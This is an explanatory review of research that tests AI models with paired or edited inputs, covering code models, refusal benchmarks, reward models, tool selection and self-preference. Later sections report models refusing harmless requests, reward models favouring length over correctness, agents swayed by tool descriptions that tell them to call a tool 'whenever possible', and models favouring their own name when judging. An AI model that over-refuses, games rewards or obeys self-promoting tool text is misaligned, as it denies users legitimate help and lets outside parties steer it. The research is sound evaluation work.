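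That version also says that she "spent $1100" on four baskets at 25 cents each and an unknown number at a dollar each. The intended answer is 1,088 of the dollar baskets, which treats $1,100 as the money she started with. A model that took the sentence literally would answer 1,099.

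## Testing on program code, where function can be checked by running it

People can argue about whether an edited word problem still has its intended answer. With an edited program, they can usually run both versions and compare the outputs. This short Python function counts the scores of 50 or more:

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    count = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s >= 50:
            count += 1
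    return count
```

A *behaviour-preserving* edit changes the code but not what it does, while a *behaviour-altering* edit changes what it does.

| Edit | Type | Result for the scores 30, 50 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 |
| Rename `count` to `total` | Preserving | 2 |
| Replace `s >= 50` with `not (s < 50)` | Preserving | 2 |
| Replace `s >= 50` with `s > 50` | Altering | 1 |
| Replace `count += 1` with `count -= 1` | Altering | −2 |

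Running the code is a good but imperfect check. The version with `s > 50` gives the same result as the original for the scores 30 and 80, so a researcher who tried only those scores would mistake an altering edit for a preserving one. The rewritten comparison, listed above as preserving, changes the result when a score is NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for undefined results. Comparing NaN with 50 in either direction gives "false", so the original function leaves out a NaN score while the rewritten one counts it.

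### Metamorphic testing

Testers often don't know the right output for an input, which software engineers call the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by checking whether two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, De Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.2, so if the program gives two different results, it has a fault. CheckList's invariance and directional tests work the same way.

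For models that read code, the usual metamorphic relation is that an edit that preserves the code's behaviour shouldn't change the model's answer. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of such models, all of which tested whether the models were robust to changes in their input. This covers only invariance, but a metamorphic relation can also require the answer to change. For example, if a programmer repairs the only security flaw in a piece of code, a flaw detector should stop calling it vulnerable.

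### Detectors that miss a repair

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested both relations on five deep-learning systems designed to detect flaws in code. They trained the systems on SARD, a large public collection of flawed and repaired C and C++ code. In one flawed example, the code reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies ten integers into it. The integers normally take up 40 bytes, so the copy overwrites neighbouring memory. Reserving 9 bytes keeps the flaw, and reserving 40 removes it.

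The researchers made edits like these for ten kinds of flaw. A program can overwrite memory and still print the right output, so running it normally wouldn't confirm that an edit had worked. They checked the edits by hand in a sample of 363 files.

Edits that kept the flaw changed about 2% of the detectors' verdicts on average, and edits that removed it changed only about 16%. The table gives each detector's average across the kinds of flaw, calculated from the published results.

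| Detector | Verdict unchanged when the flaw stayed | Verdict changed when the flaw was gone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 98.6% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepDFA | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 93.8% | 30.3% |

LineVul is the best detector by the first column and the worst by the second. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would get the same two scores. An unchanging verdict is a failure because a detector is only useful if its verdict depends on whether the flaw is there. A programmer who fixed the flaw would keep getting the same warning and might well conclude that the fix hadn't worked.

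The detectors responded to function a little. They changed 16% of their verdicts after edits that removed the flaw and 2% after edits that kept it, even though the two kinds of edit often changed the same number in the same line. But not all of the changed verdicts are evidence that the detectors were sensitive to the flaw. On code that frees the same piece of memory twice, SySeVR changed 92% of its verdicts when edits removed the flaw and still changed 36% when they kept it.

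Despite the 2% figure, the detectors were not robust in general. When Das and colleagues renamed variables and functions, LineVul's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) fell by 68%. When they added the line `if (0 == 1) return;` to each function, which has no effect because 0 never equals 1, DeepWukong's recall (the share of flaws it finds) fell by 29% and ReVeal's fell by 21%.

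This is probably because the detectors had learned from their training data to treat a condition that can never be true, such as `if (5 != 5)`, as a sign that the code was safe. SARD's repaired code contains such a condition in 326 files.

### Why another study found 49% instead of 2%

Hort and colleagues rejected 23 of 39 code transformations that supposedly preserve behaviour and applied the other 16 to real C and C++ functions. They tested VulBERTa and PLBART, two language models fine-tuned to detect vulnerable code. The models' verdicts changed in 49% of cases, from vulnerable to safe in 25% and from safe to vulnerable in 24%.

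This is close to what two unrelated sets of verdicts would give. If a model calls half of all functions vulnerable, and its verdict on an edited function has nothing to do with its verdict on the original, the two will differ 50% of the time. VulBERTa classified 64.7% of the original functions correctly. When the researchers took a majority vote over each original and its edited versions, accuracy fell to 51.4%, which is worse than always answering "not vulnerable" (about 54%).

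The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap between 2% and 49%:

- **The edits.** Das and colleagues' flaw-keeping edits often changed a single number. Hort and colleagues could apply only four of their transformations to every function, and those changed spacing or comments or added code that does nothing. These four account for nearly two thirds of all the edited functions.
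- **The code.** Many of the SARD programs are artificial examples, and the detectors had trained on the same collection. Hort and colleagues used code from real projects, on which their models were not much better than guessing. A model that is unsure of its verdict needs only a small push to change it.
- **The starting point.** Das and colleagues edited flawed code when testing for flaws, whereas Hort and colleagues edited both flawed and safe functions.

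The type of edit probably matters a lot, since LineVul responded to a change of names but not to any change to a flaw. To find out how much, researchers would have to test both sets of detectors on both sets of edits. The transformed code may also have been formatted in a way that the two language models had never seen, in which case the 49% would partly reflect the unfamiliar formatting.

The 2% result is not simply better than the 49% result, because one set of detectors mostly ignored a change that mattered and the other reacted to changes that didn't.

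### Writing tests for an altered program

A yes-or-no verdict reveals little about how a model understood the code. Writing a software test reveals more, because the model has to choose an input and predict what the program will do with it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for edited Java and Python programs. Each model saw only the edited program, in a fresh session, and had to write tests that the program would pass.

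Five kinds of edit, such as changing `range(n)` to `range(n-1)`, altered the program's function, and nine kinds, such as adding an empty `else` block, preserved it.

| | Original programs | After altering edits | After preserving edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 100% | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Average lines edited | – | 1.0 | 2.4 |

(Branch coverage is the share of a program's possible decisions that the tests exercise.)

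Of the 23,977 tests that failed after altering edits, 23,737 passed on the original programs and ran the part of the code that the edit had changed. In one case, the original program read a number n and then n strings, and counted the distinct strings. The edited version read only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10, but the edited program printed 9.

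Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on programs they had seen in training. The tests describe the original program, which the models had not seen in that session. But a model could have guessed the program's purpose from the rest of the code. A program that asks for n strings and reads n − 1 looks like a mistake, and a programmer might write the same test to expose it. Such a test would still break the instruction to write tests that pass, but writing it wouldn't require remembering the original. Testing the models on private programs written after their training would help separate the two explanations.

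### Could chance explain the failures?

The original programs have a 100% pass rate because, for each model, the researchers kept trying programs until they had 100 for which every test passed. They call this "a flawless control group" and attribute any later drop to the edits. But the models' answers vary from run to run, and the paper doesn't report re-running the unedited programs, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean.

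The possible size of this effect differs greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 180 Java programs to get 100 perfect sets of tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 2,155 Python programs. If each set has 13 tests, about the average, and every test has the same independent chance of passing, these figures imply a 96% chance per test for Claude and 79% for Gemini. Under these assumptions, if the researchers had asked Gemini again about the programs they kept, its pass rate would have fallen from 100% to 79% without any edits. Programs differ in difficulty, so the real effect is probably smaller, but only a re-run could measure it.

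The failing tests are evidence against chance, at least for the altering edits. A test with a random mistake in it should usually fail on the original program as well, but at most 240 of the 119,163 tests written after altering edits did. Some of those 240 may have counted only because they missed the edited part of the code. Random mistakes therefore seem to have been very rare.

This makes the result for preserving edits puzzling. These edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a test that fails on the edited version should normally fail on the original too. The average pass rate of 78.9% seems to mean that about a fifth of these tests were mistakes, compared with 0.2% after altering edits. It is hard to see why adding an empty `else` block would cause about a hundred times as many mistakes as changing an operator.

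How the researchers averaged the results may be part of the explanation. If 23,977 of 119,163 tests failed, then 79.9% passed, but the paper reports 66.5% and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the researchers averaged over programs and scored any set of tests that wouldn't run as zero. If so, the figure for preserving edits may also be too low, and the true drop could be much smaller than 21 points. Until someone recalculates both figures in the same way, the gap between 66.5% and 78.9% is weak evidence about the models. The count of failing tests that pass on the original doesn't depend on the averaging.

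### Some "preserving" edits change the task

Several of the preserving edits also gave a test writer good reason to write different tests. One added an unused parameter to a function, which left its calculation unchanged but meant that any test calling it directly had to supply an extra value. After this edit, the average number of tests fell from 13.2 to 8.1, and line coverage fell to 65.7%.

Others added a comment that misdescribed the code, such as "Returns sum" above code that does something else. A test writer may reasonably rely on a comment, so adding an empty `else` block or renaming a local variable is a fairer test of invariance.

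Haroon and colleagues also argue that models respond to how much of a program's text changes, not to how the change affects its behaviour. They compared each new set of tests with the set for the original program, counting two tests as the same if they ran the same lines. The models added or dropped an average of 22.7 tests after edits that preserved the program's behaviour, compared with 18.5 after edits that altered it.

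But the preserving edits were more than twice as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of an edit's length from the effect of its type. Two sets of tests for the same unedited program would also differ, and the paper doesn't report by how much. The pass rates don't fit the argument well either, since they fell further after the shorter edits.

Pass rates varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini's pass rate was 82.9% after edits that altered a program's function and 90.9% after edits that preserved it. The rates for Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model, were 40.7% and 55.9%. GPT-5.2 had the best line coverage on the original programs, but its pass rate fell to 56.2% after function-altering edits. These figures don't rank the models reliably, because the researchers selected a separate set of programs for each one.

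### Old bugs and new bugs

If models rely on memory, edits that preserve a program's function should hurt their performance more on code they have seen before. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections of real Java bugs. Defects4J is old and widely used, so its bugs and their fixes have probably appeared in many models' training data. The bugs in GitBug-Java date from 2023.

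The researchers rewrote the faulty functions without changing their behaviour, for example by replacing names with synonyms or turning `i++` into `i += 1`. They then asked models to fix the original and rewritten versions ten times each. A fix counted as successful if it passed the project's tests.

| Model | Collection | Bugs | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Defects4J | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
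| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defects4J | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| StarCoder2 7B | Defects4J | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GitBug-Java | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

All seven models, including three not shown here, did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. On GitBug-Java, Claude and GPT-4o each did about as well on the rewritten bugs as on the originals. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by more than the 5.8 points it lost on Defects4J, but with only 15 bugs the drop was not statistically significant.

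This pattern fits the memory explanation, but two problems weaken the contrast. With 37 bugs or fewer, a drop of 4 or 5 points would be hard to detect. The models may also have seen the GitBug-Java bugs in training, since the bugs date from January to October 2023 and the models' training data extend to October or November of that year.

The table includes only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form, which creates another false drop. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt. In ten attempts, it will fix about 46% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those bugs will be 6/0.46, or 13%. On ten new attempts at the same bugs, its rate will return to 6%. StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1% almost exactly matches this pattern, so the rewriting may have had no effect on it. The bias is much smaller for a model like Claude that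 usually succeeds, because few of its bugs are included by luck.

De Koning and colleagues also measured how familiar the original code was to four open models. They used the *negative log-likelihood*, which for each token is:

NLL = −log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A low value means the code was easy for the model to predict, possibly because the code was in its training data. More familiar code tended to have larger drops, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.40. The highest of the four correlations, for StarCoder2, was not statistically significant.

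However, the researchers calculated these correlations only for the more familiar half of the bugs. Among the least familiar bugs, the drops grew again for three of the four models. Easily predicted code may also be simpler, so the models fix it more often and there is more room for a drop. The results make some memorisation likely, but they don't show how much of a model's success on the original bugs depends on it.

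### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Another approach is to show a model two programs and ask whether they always give the same output. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind called CETBench. Some of its items start with two identical copies of a program. The researchers then apply one to five edits and run the result on the original problem's test cases. A version must pass every case if all its edits preserve the program's function, and must fail at least one if any edit alters it.

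Many altering edits resemble a preserving one. For example, one preserving edit reverses an `if` condition and swaps the two blocks of code that follow it, while its altering counterpart only reverses the condition. This makes it harder for a model to answer by recognising the type of edit. The table shows the share of correct answers for pairs that started out identical, with 200 pairs in each column.

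| Model | Preserving edits (correct answer: equivalent) | Altering edits (correct answer: not equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder has the highest score in the first column because it labels nearly every pair equivalent, including about 97% of pairs that solve entirely different problems. GPT-5.1 did well on both kinds of edit, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer or by relying on the overall similarity between the programs.

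GPT-5.1 did much worse when the two programs were different correct solutions to the same problem. Before any edits, it called only about half of these pairs equivalent. After edits that changed what a program does, 92.6% of its answers were correct, but it would have answered "not equivalent" for many of these pairs without the edits. Oza and colleagues read other models' written reasoning and found many correct "not equivalent" answers that gave the different algorithms as the reason and missed the edit.

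Some of GPT-5.1's apparent errors may not be errors, though. Two correct solutions to a contest problem have to agree only on inputs that the contest allows. CETBench defines equivalence over all inputs and doesn't show the model the problem. A model could therefore correctly answer "not equivalent" because two solutions differ on, say, negative numbers, and be marked wrong. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) also reports that models label equivalent programs as different too often.

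Some newer models have almost perfect scores on short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five edits to introductory Python programs. Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the programs were equivalent in 99.69% of 4,500 pairs, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 98.16%. Both are open models and not the strongest available. Qwen3's score fell to 88.02% when the prompt didn't ask it to reason step by step. GPT-4.1-nano had the opposite bias to DeepSeek-Coder, recognising 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones.

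The researchers also showed models the list of nine possible edits and asked which one had changed the program's behaviour. GPT-OSS-120B was right 97.07% of the time and Mistral-Small-24B only 54.44%, although Mistral-Small-24B had judged equivalence correctly in 94.71% of pairs. It therefore often reached the correct verdict without identifying which edit mattered.

These edits may be easier to recognise than CETBench's. The edits that change the code's behaviour swap plus with minus, "and" with "or", or "true" with "false", or reverse comparisons. Those that preserve it make changes such as adding an unused variable. A simple program that looked for swapped operators could probably answer many of the questions without working out what the code does. Saghatchian and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show how well such a program would do.

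A model can't pass just by recognising the type of edit if it has to prove its answer. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asks models for proofs of equivalence that a computer can check. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks, but the share of proofs the checker accepted ranged from 36% to 94%. With feedback from the checker, the overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to 80%. An accepted proof is much better evidence than a correct "yes", but a rejected proof is harder to interpret, because the model may have understood both programs and made a mistake in the proof's formal language.

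## Testing refusals, reward models, tool choice and self-preference

For much of the behaviour that matters for safety, researchers can't determine the right answer by running a program, and the surface feature often carries some real information about the functional property. They have tested four behaviours of this kind.

| Behaviour | Functional property | Rival cue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Whether an answer would help someone do harm | Alarming words |
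| Scoring an answer | Whether it is correct and relevant | Length and formatting |
| Choosing a tool | Whether the tool can do the job | Claims in its description |
| Favouring one AI model over others | Which model is actually answering | The name in the model's instructions |

### Harmful requests and alarming words

Separating harm from alarming wording takes four kinds of question, as in this invented example:

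| | With "break into" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How can I break into acting? | How can I get started in acting? |
| Harmful | How can I break into a house? | How can I get into someone's house without them knowing? |

A model that goes by harm should refuse the bottom row. A model that goes by the phrase should refuse the left-hand column.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They then made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. The harmful questions catch a model that answers everything. The table shows how often each model refused the harmless ones. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.)

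| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt looks best in this table, but it complied with even the most harmful requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of those.

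Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to certain words. Some of the refusals don't fit this explanation well. When someone asked how to kill a person in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help with killing in a video game or in real life, so it refused even though it had registered the context. Most of GPT-4's refusals were of questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and the kind of information requested seems to have triggered them. XSTest can't show whether particular words caused the refusals because it covers only the left-hand column of the table above. Researchers would also need to ask the same questions without those words.

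Current models rarely fail XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public test sets. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of requests that look harmful but are supposed to be safe. XSTest has been public for three years, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar questions. The FalseReject prompts may also be closer to harmful requests, in which case some of those refusals are defensible.

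An over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts produced it. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own tests from late 2025, gives rates of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below any rate reported on FalseReject.

### Changing one word, or only the request

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, made the missing comparison for eight small open models. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same way, as a control, changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

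The control also shows that regression to the mean, a risk when researchers choose prompts that a model has refused, had only a small effect. However, the researchers used the model's internal activations to find an influential word in each prompt, so the result is closer to the maximum effect of one word than to the effect of a typical word. Even these influential words produced only partial drops.

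The effects of adding a word are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added a word to the end of each, one of the ten their method ranked most likely to cause a refusal. Refusals rose 37 points more than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request. A reader could reasonably do the same, so the added word may have changed what the prompt appeared to ask for.

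Harmless wording can also trigger refusals, which a test built from a list of dangerous words would miss. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests in the training data, such as ordinary phrases people use when asking for help. One example is a request for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 refused such requests less often as the researchers reworded them to be less like the harmful originals.

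Other experiments keep the topic the same and change what the user asks for. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models always complied with 263 of the rewritten requests, so the topic alone could not have caused those refusals. But the rewrites changed the wording as well as the purpose. A fairer test would include a second rewrite of each request that still asked for something usable.

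*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs like these for training. The prompts in each pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a position or persuade people. Training on the pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless requests, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high. Both results matter because a model that had simply become more compliant would also have refused fewer of the harmful requests.

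### Proteins of increasing risk

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of protein-design tasks, each with three tasks at different levels of danger, and ran them on 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The tasks in one set are to design a protein that binds to a human protein, one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

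Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To see whether the refusals depended on the risk, Weidener and colleagues used a score called Youden's J:

J = (refusal rate for the riskiest tasks) − (refusal rate for the harmless tasks)

J is an average differential response, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh for total refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of the tasks. Since each risk level makes up a third of the tasks, it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless ones, so its J can't be above about 0.15.

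The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models refused them every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused about 1% of the time. These requests identify models that refuse almost nothing, but the harmless tasks are also needed to distinguish careful judgement from refusing everything.

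Weidener and colleagues checked that the prompts at the three risk levels didn't differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. But the published example of a high-risk prompt describes the target as a toxin and labels it a "select agent", the official term for a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The risk and the alarming words therefore change together, so a model could get a high J by reacting to the label. Researchers could test this by removing the label from the toxin prompt but keeping the protein's name. A model that knows what the protein is should respond the same way.

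It also isn't clear that a model should refuse the riskiest tasks. A protein that binds to a toxin might be useful in an antidote, and these prompts, unlike the 15 that models should refuse, still have a legitimate research purpose. J measures how well a model separates the risk levels, but not whether it refuses the right tasks.

### Real requests from cyber defenders

Requests from real users show how often such problems arise, but they don't come in matched pairs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but the students wrote different requests for different jobs, so requests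 with those terms may have been closer to attacks in content as well as wording.

Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier based only on whether a request contained an alarming term or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. They conclude that the models respond to similarity in meaning rather than to keywords.

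However, a simpler explanation for the low keyword score is that few requests contained the keywords. The published refusal rates imply that only about 5% of requests did, and that these account for roughly an eighth of all refusals. Keywords could strongly affect those requests and still be poor predictors overall. Embeddings also contain information about individual words, so their high score doesn't show that the models were using meaning.

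### Refusals that don't come from the model

Some refusals come from a separate classifier that screens requests or answers, rather than from the model being tested. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, Jordan found that 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's over-refusals came from such a filter. In *RefusalBench*, a content filter produced every Claude refusal of the 15 clearly harmful requests. Researchers who want to know what the model represents should count these blocks separately, although the total still matters to users who need an answer.

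The distinction matters more as companies add stronger filters. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But it says the classifiers on the later Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses as a precaution, though less often than those on Fable 5 did at launch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how these blocks complicated outside tests of Fable 5. In one set of ten benchmarks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks in place of Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI published one score that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so neither score measures Fable 5 alone. In a test with paired prompts, a filter that reacts to keywords could make a model look insensitive to meaning when it isn't.

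### Reward models: quality or length

Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In the usual method, the probability that answer A₁ is better than A₂ depends on the difference between their scores, s₁ and s₂:

P(A₁ is better) = 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If the better answers in the training data are usually longer, the model can learn to reward length. Suppose it adds 1 point when an answer is correct and 1.5 points when it is long and neatly formatted. A test that sets substance against style would then give these results:

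| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Score difference | Probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 2.5 | 92% |
| Same length as the wrong one | Same length as the correct one | 1.0 | 73% |
| Short | Long | −0.5 | 38% |

This imaginary model would do well on ordinary test data, where most pairs resemble the first row, but it would prefer the wrong answer in the last row. The middle row shows that it does respond to correctness, which we couldn't tell from the last row alone.

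RATE, the double-rewriting method, measures how much such features affect a score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead tried to change what the reward model learns. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial training pairs:

- In a *causal* pair, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy. The reward model learns to give the better version a probability near 1.
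- In a *neutral* pair, two answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither is any use there, so the reward model learns to give each a probability near 0.5.

The causal pairs are meant to teach the reward model to respond to differences in quality, and the neutral pairs to ignore surface features. Both are needed because rewriting an answer to improve one feature can change others. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, training on the causal pair rewards length as well as clarity. The neutral pair puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, even though one is still longer. With this approach, researchers don't have to list the surface features in advance.

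Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4% (the paper's introduction gives 4.5%). Gains reached up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome was also more robust on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models give consistent results when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

Even with the neutral pairs, a reward model could learn that all answers to the wrong question are equally bad and still favour long answers to the right one. The reWordBench result is some evidence against this, but the last row of the table above would test it more directly, by comparing short correct answers with long wrong ones to the same question. The improvement on RewardBench is less informative, since a model can become more accurate without relying less on length.

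### Choosing a tool by its description

An AI agent often has to choose between software tools knowing only each tool's name, description and required inputs. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the description matters. For each of 258 user requests with one suitable tool, they added a second tool that was identical except for an edited description.

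Position alone had a very large effect. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran every request in both orders. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. (A model could use both.)

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited | GPT-4.1: original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited | Qwen2.5-7B: original |
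|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective one and should be called whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
| Adds an example of use | 47.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
| Says OpenAI trusts the tool | 55.2% | 42.2% | 39.0% | 36.8% |
| Makes the description longer | 49.4% | 37.4% | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| Combines several edits | 75.6% | 6.2% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

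The two models react to different claims. Qwen2.5-7B largely ignored the mention of OpenAI, and its figures of 39.0% and 36.8% are close to what it would get by always taking the first tool. In a wider test of ten models, o4-mini reacted most strongly to the claim that a tool was the most effective, correctly using the tool with that claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

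These experiments test only invariance, because the two tools always do the same thing. An agent that preferred working tools to broken ones, and used the description only to break ties, would produce the same figures. The crow experiment would have had this weakness if every tool had had a hook at both ends. The experiments lack a choice between a working tool with a plain description and a broken tool with an impressive one.

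The figures also don't measure how strongly the agent trusts a claim. If a claim makes it even slightly more likely that a tool is good, and the agent has no other information, the best policy is to choose that tool every time. A ratio of 7 to 1, or even 100 to 0, could therefore result from very weak evidence.

Whether calling a tool "actively maintained" is evidence of its quality depends on who writes the descriptions. Suppose two tools seem equally likely to be the better one, and only one is described as actively maintained. If good tools are described this way twice as often as bad ones, the odds that the tool with the phrase is better are 2 to 1. If anyone can freely add the phrase, it will appear as often for bad tools as for good ones, and the odds return to even. Trusting descriptions is reasonable inside a company that checks them, but much less so in an open marketplace.

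The edits also differ in kind. An example of use can help an agent call the tool correctly, so it isn't purely a surface feature. The claim that a tool is the most effective is at least about its function. The statement that an agent should call the tool whenever possible is an instruction, which the agent may have good reason to follow if its operator wrote it, but not if the tool's seller did.

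Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what it does. They suggest giving agents reliable records of tools' past performance. With such records, researchers could also run a better experiment. They could show an agent that a plainly described tool had succeeded in nine of ten trials, then vary the record of an impressively described tool from nine successes down to one. The point at which the agent switches to the plainly described tool would show how many failures the impressive description can outweigh. An agent that still chose the impressively described tool after one success in ten would be making a clear mistake, even if descriptions are usually honest.

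### A model given another model's name

AI models often evaluate the work of other AI models, so it matters whether they favour their own work. Earlier researchers had found that models rate their own writing highly, but a model may write in a style it rates highly without recognising the text as its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran five studies on four models, with about 20,000 queries in total, for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. In the main task, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of positive and negative words, and had to put one of the names beside each word. A model with no preference would make pairings that favour its own name 50% of the time.

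On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers. But through the API, the interface that software developers use, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 51% of answers against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither significantly different from chance.

Lehr and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was responsible. The website's prompt apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the API has no such line. Without it, the models were easily confused about their identity. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the leading question of which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

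The website and the API might also differ in other ways, so the researchers stayed with the API and added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its real name or the name of its rival in that comparison. The table shows how often each model favoured its real name.

| Model and comparison | Given its real name | Given the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
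| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The first and third rows form a crossed design, with each of two models given each of two names. When the system prompt used the name Gemini, GPT-4o favoured Gemini in 99.8% of its answers and Gemini did so in 98.9%, so the choice of model made almost no difference. When it used the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured Gemini in 5.7% of its answers and Gemini did so in 55.6%. On average, changing the name shifted the preference by about 69 points, and changing the model shifted it by about 25.

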